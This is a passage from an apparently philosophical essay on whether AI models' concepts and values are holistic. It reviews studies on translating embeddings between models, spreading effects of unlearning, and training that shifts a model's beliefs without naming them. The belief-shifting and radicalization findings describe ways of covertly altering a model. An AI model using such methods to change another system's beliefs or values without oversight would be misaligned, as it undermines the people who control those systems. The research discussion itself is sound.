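If meaning depends on relations, it should be possible to translate between two systems by their relations alone. ABSURDIST did this for small sets of concepts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did it for the vectors that different models assign to whole passages of text. They trained each translator on two collections of a million short texts, with a different model encoding each collection and no pairs to show which vectors matched. The training had three main aims:

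- A translated vector should be indistinguishable from a real one in the target space.
- Translating a vector there and back should return it to where it started.
- The relations between texts should stay the same after translation.

The researchers tested each translator by finding the real vector closest to each translated one among 8,192 candidates. The closest vector belonged to the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The cosine similarity between a translated vector and the right one averaged between 0.74 and 0.92. Some of the models were closely related and already placed texts in similar positions. For unrelated models, the untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

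The third aim, which concerned relations, was essential to this, but so were the other two. For one pair of models, dropping any one of the three reduced accuracy from 91% to zero. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result, much as de Blanc did with the corridor. The method also needed a lot of text. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million.

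The translators, trained on questions and Wikipedia text, worked well on most tweets but unevenly on medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%. For CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how a word's representation affects what a model goes on to produce, which is closer to a full conceptual role. For each word, they found the direction in the model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They then fitted a single rotation to turn one language model's directions into another's, using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others.

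Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow checked whether a direction translated from one model to another by rotation had the same side effects on about 2,500 other words as the receiving model's own direction. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the later ones. A more flexible translation, which could also stretch the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78. Since rotation does nearly as well, the two models must arrange their words in roughly the same shape.

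The directions also carry over to vision. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text, and rotated it into a model that can describe pictures. When they added it to one half of a picture of two dogs, the model's description had an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. This worked in 92% of tests across a range of such pairs. But with image classifiers trained without any text, a translated direction had only about a fifth of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) likewise finds that language and vision models match each other much less than models of the same kind do.

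We would expect this agreement if the models' concepts are approximately natural latents. But the models also learned from similar material, produced by people who mostly share a world view, so translating between the models is more like translating between two of Newton's followers than between Newton and Einstein.

### How far a change spreads

Researchers measure spread by changing one model and checking what else in it changes. Early tests in 2023 found that editing one fact in a model often didn't change the facts that follow from it. More recent work measures unwanted effects on neighbouring topics. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make a model forget dangerous biology, then asked it about 350,000 questions on topics at various distances from what it was supposed to forget. Removing knowledge of virology, for instance, may make a model worse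 at answering questions about allergies.

With all eight methods, accuracy fell most near the target and less further away. The pattern was nearly identical across four models but differed between methods, which suggests that the spread of damage depends more on the method than on the model. An agent's designers might therefore have some control over how far a revision reaches. However, losing knowledge isn't the same as revising a belief, and wrong answers don't prove that a meaning has changed, since a person could forget a lot about allergies without acquiring a new concept of an allergy.

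*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports that after researchers strengthened a belief that was important to a model, its answers about a related belief moved in the same direction, while its answers about an unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable. This too looks more like a web in which a change mainly affects nearby beliefs than one in which every change matters everywhere. A radical holist could reply that distant meanings changed slightly, but any such changes made little difference to the answers.

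### Do values move too?

Hardly any of this evidence is about values. The studies of neighbours and translation measured representations, and *RippleBench* measured knowledge. Two models might represent "patient" and "alive" in the same way even if only one has the goal of keeping patients alive.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closest to testing values. The researchers trained ten models on first-person reactions to everyday situations, using six different underlying beliefs. The training replies hardly ever named the belief. They then tested the models on things they hadn't trained, and found shifts towards the belief in every model:

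| What they tested | Shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Core and intermediate beliefs | 19.4 to 31.9 |
| Explanations of why things happen | 9.7 to 23.6 |
| Coping with situations | 8.3 to 22.2 |
| Attention and memory | 8.3 to 20.8 |

Coping is related to what an agent would do, so training in one kind of response affected more than the model's descriptions of the world. But the researchers trained reactions and found that beliefs changed as a result, whereas the argument from holism says that a change in beliefs changes values. A shift in how a model copes also doesn't show whether the content of any goal has changed. A more direct test would be to teach a model a new theory of hearts and brains, without mentioning what to do about it, and then ask it which hospital ward should keep its power.
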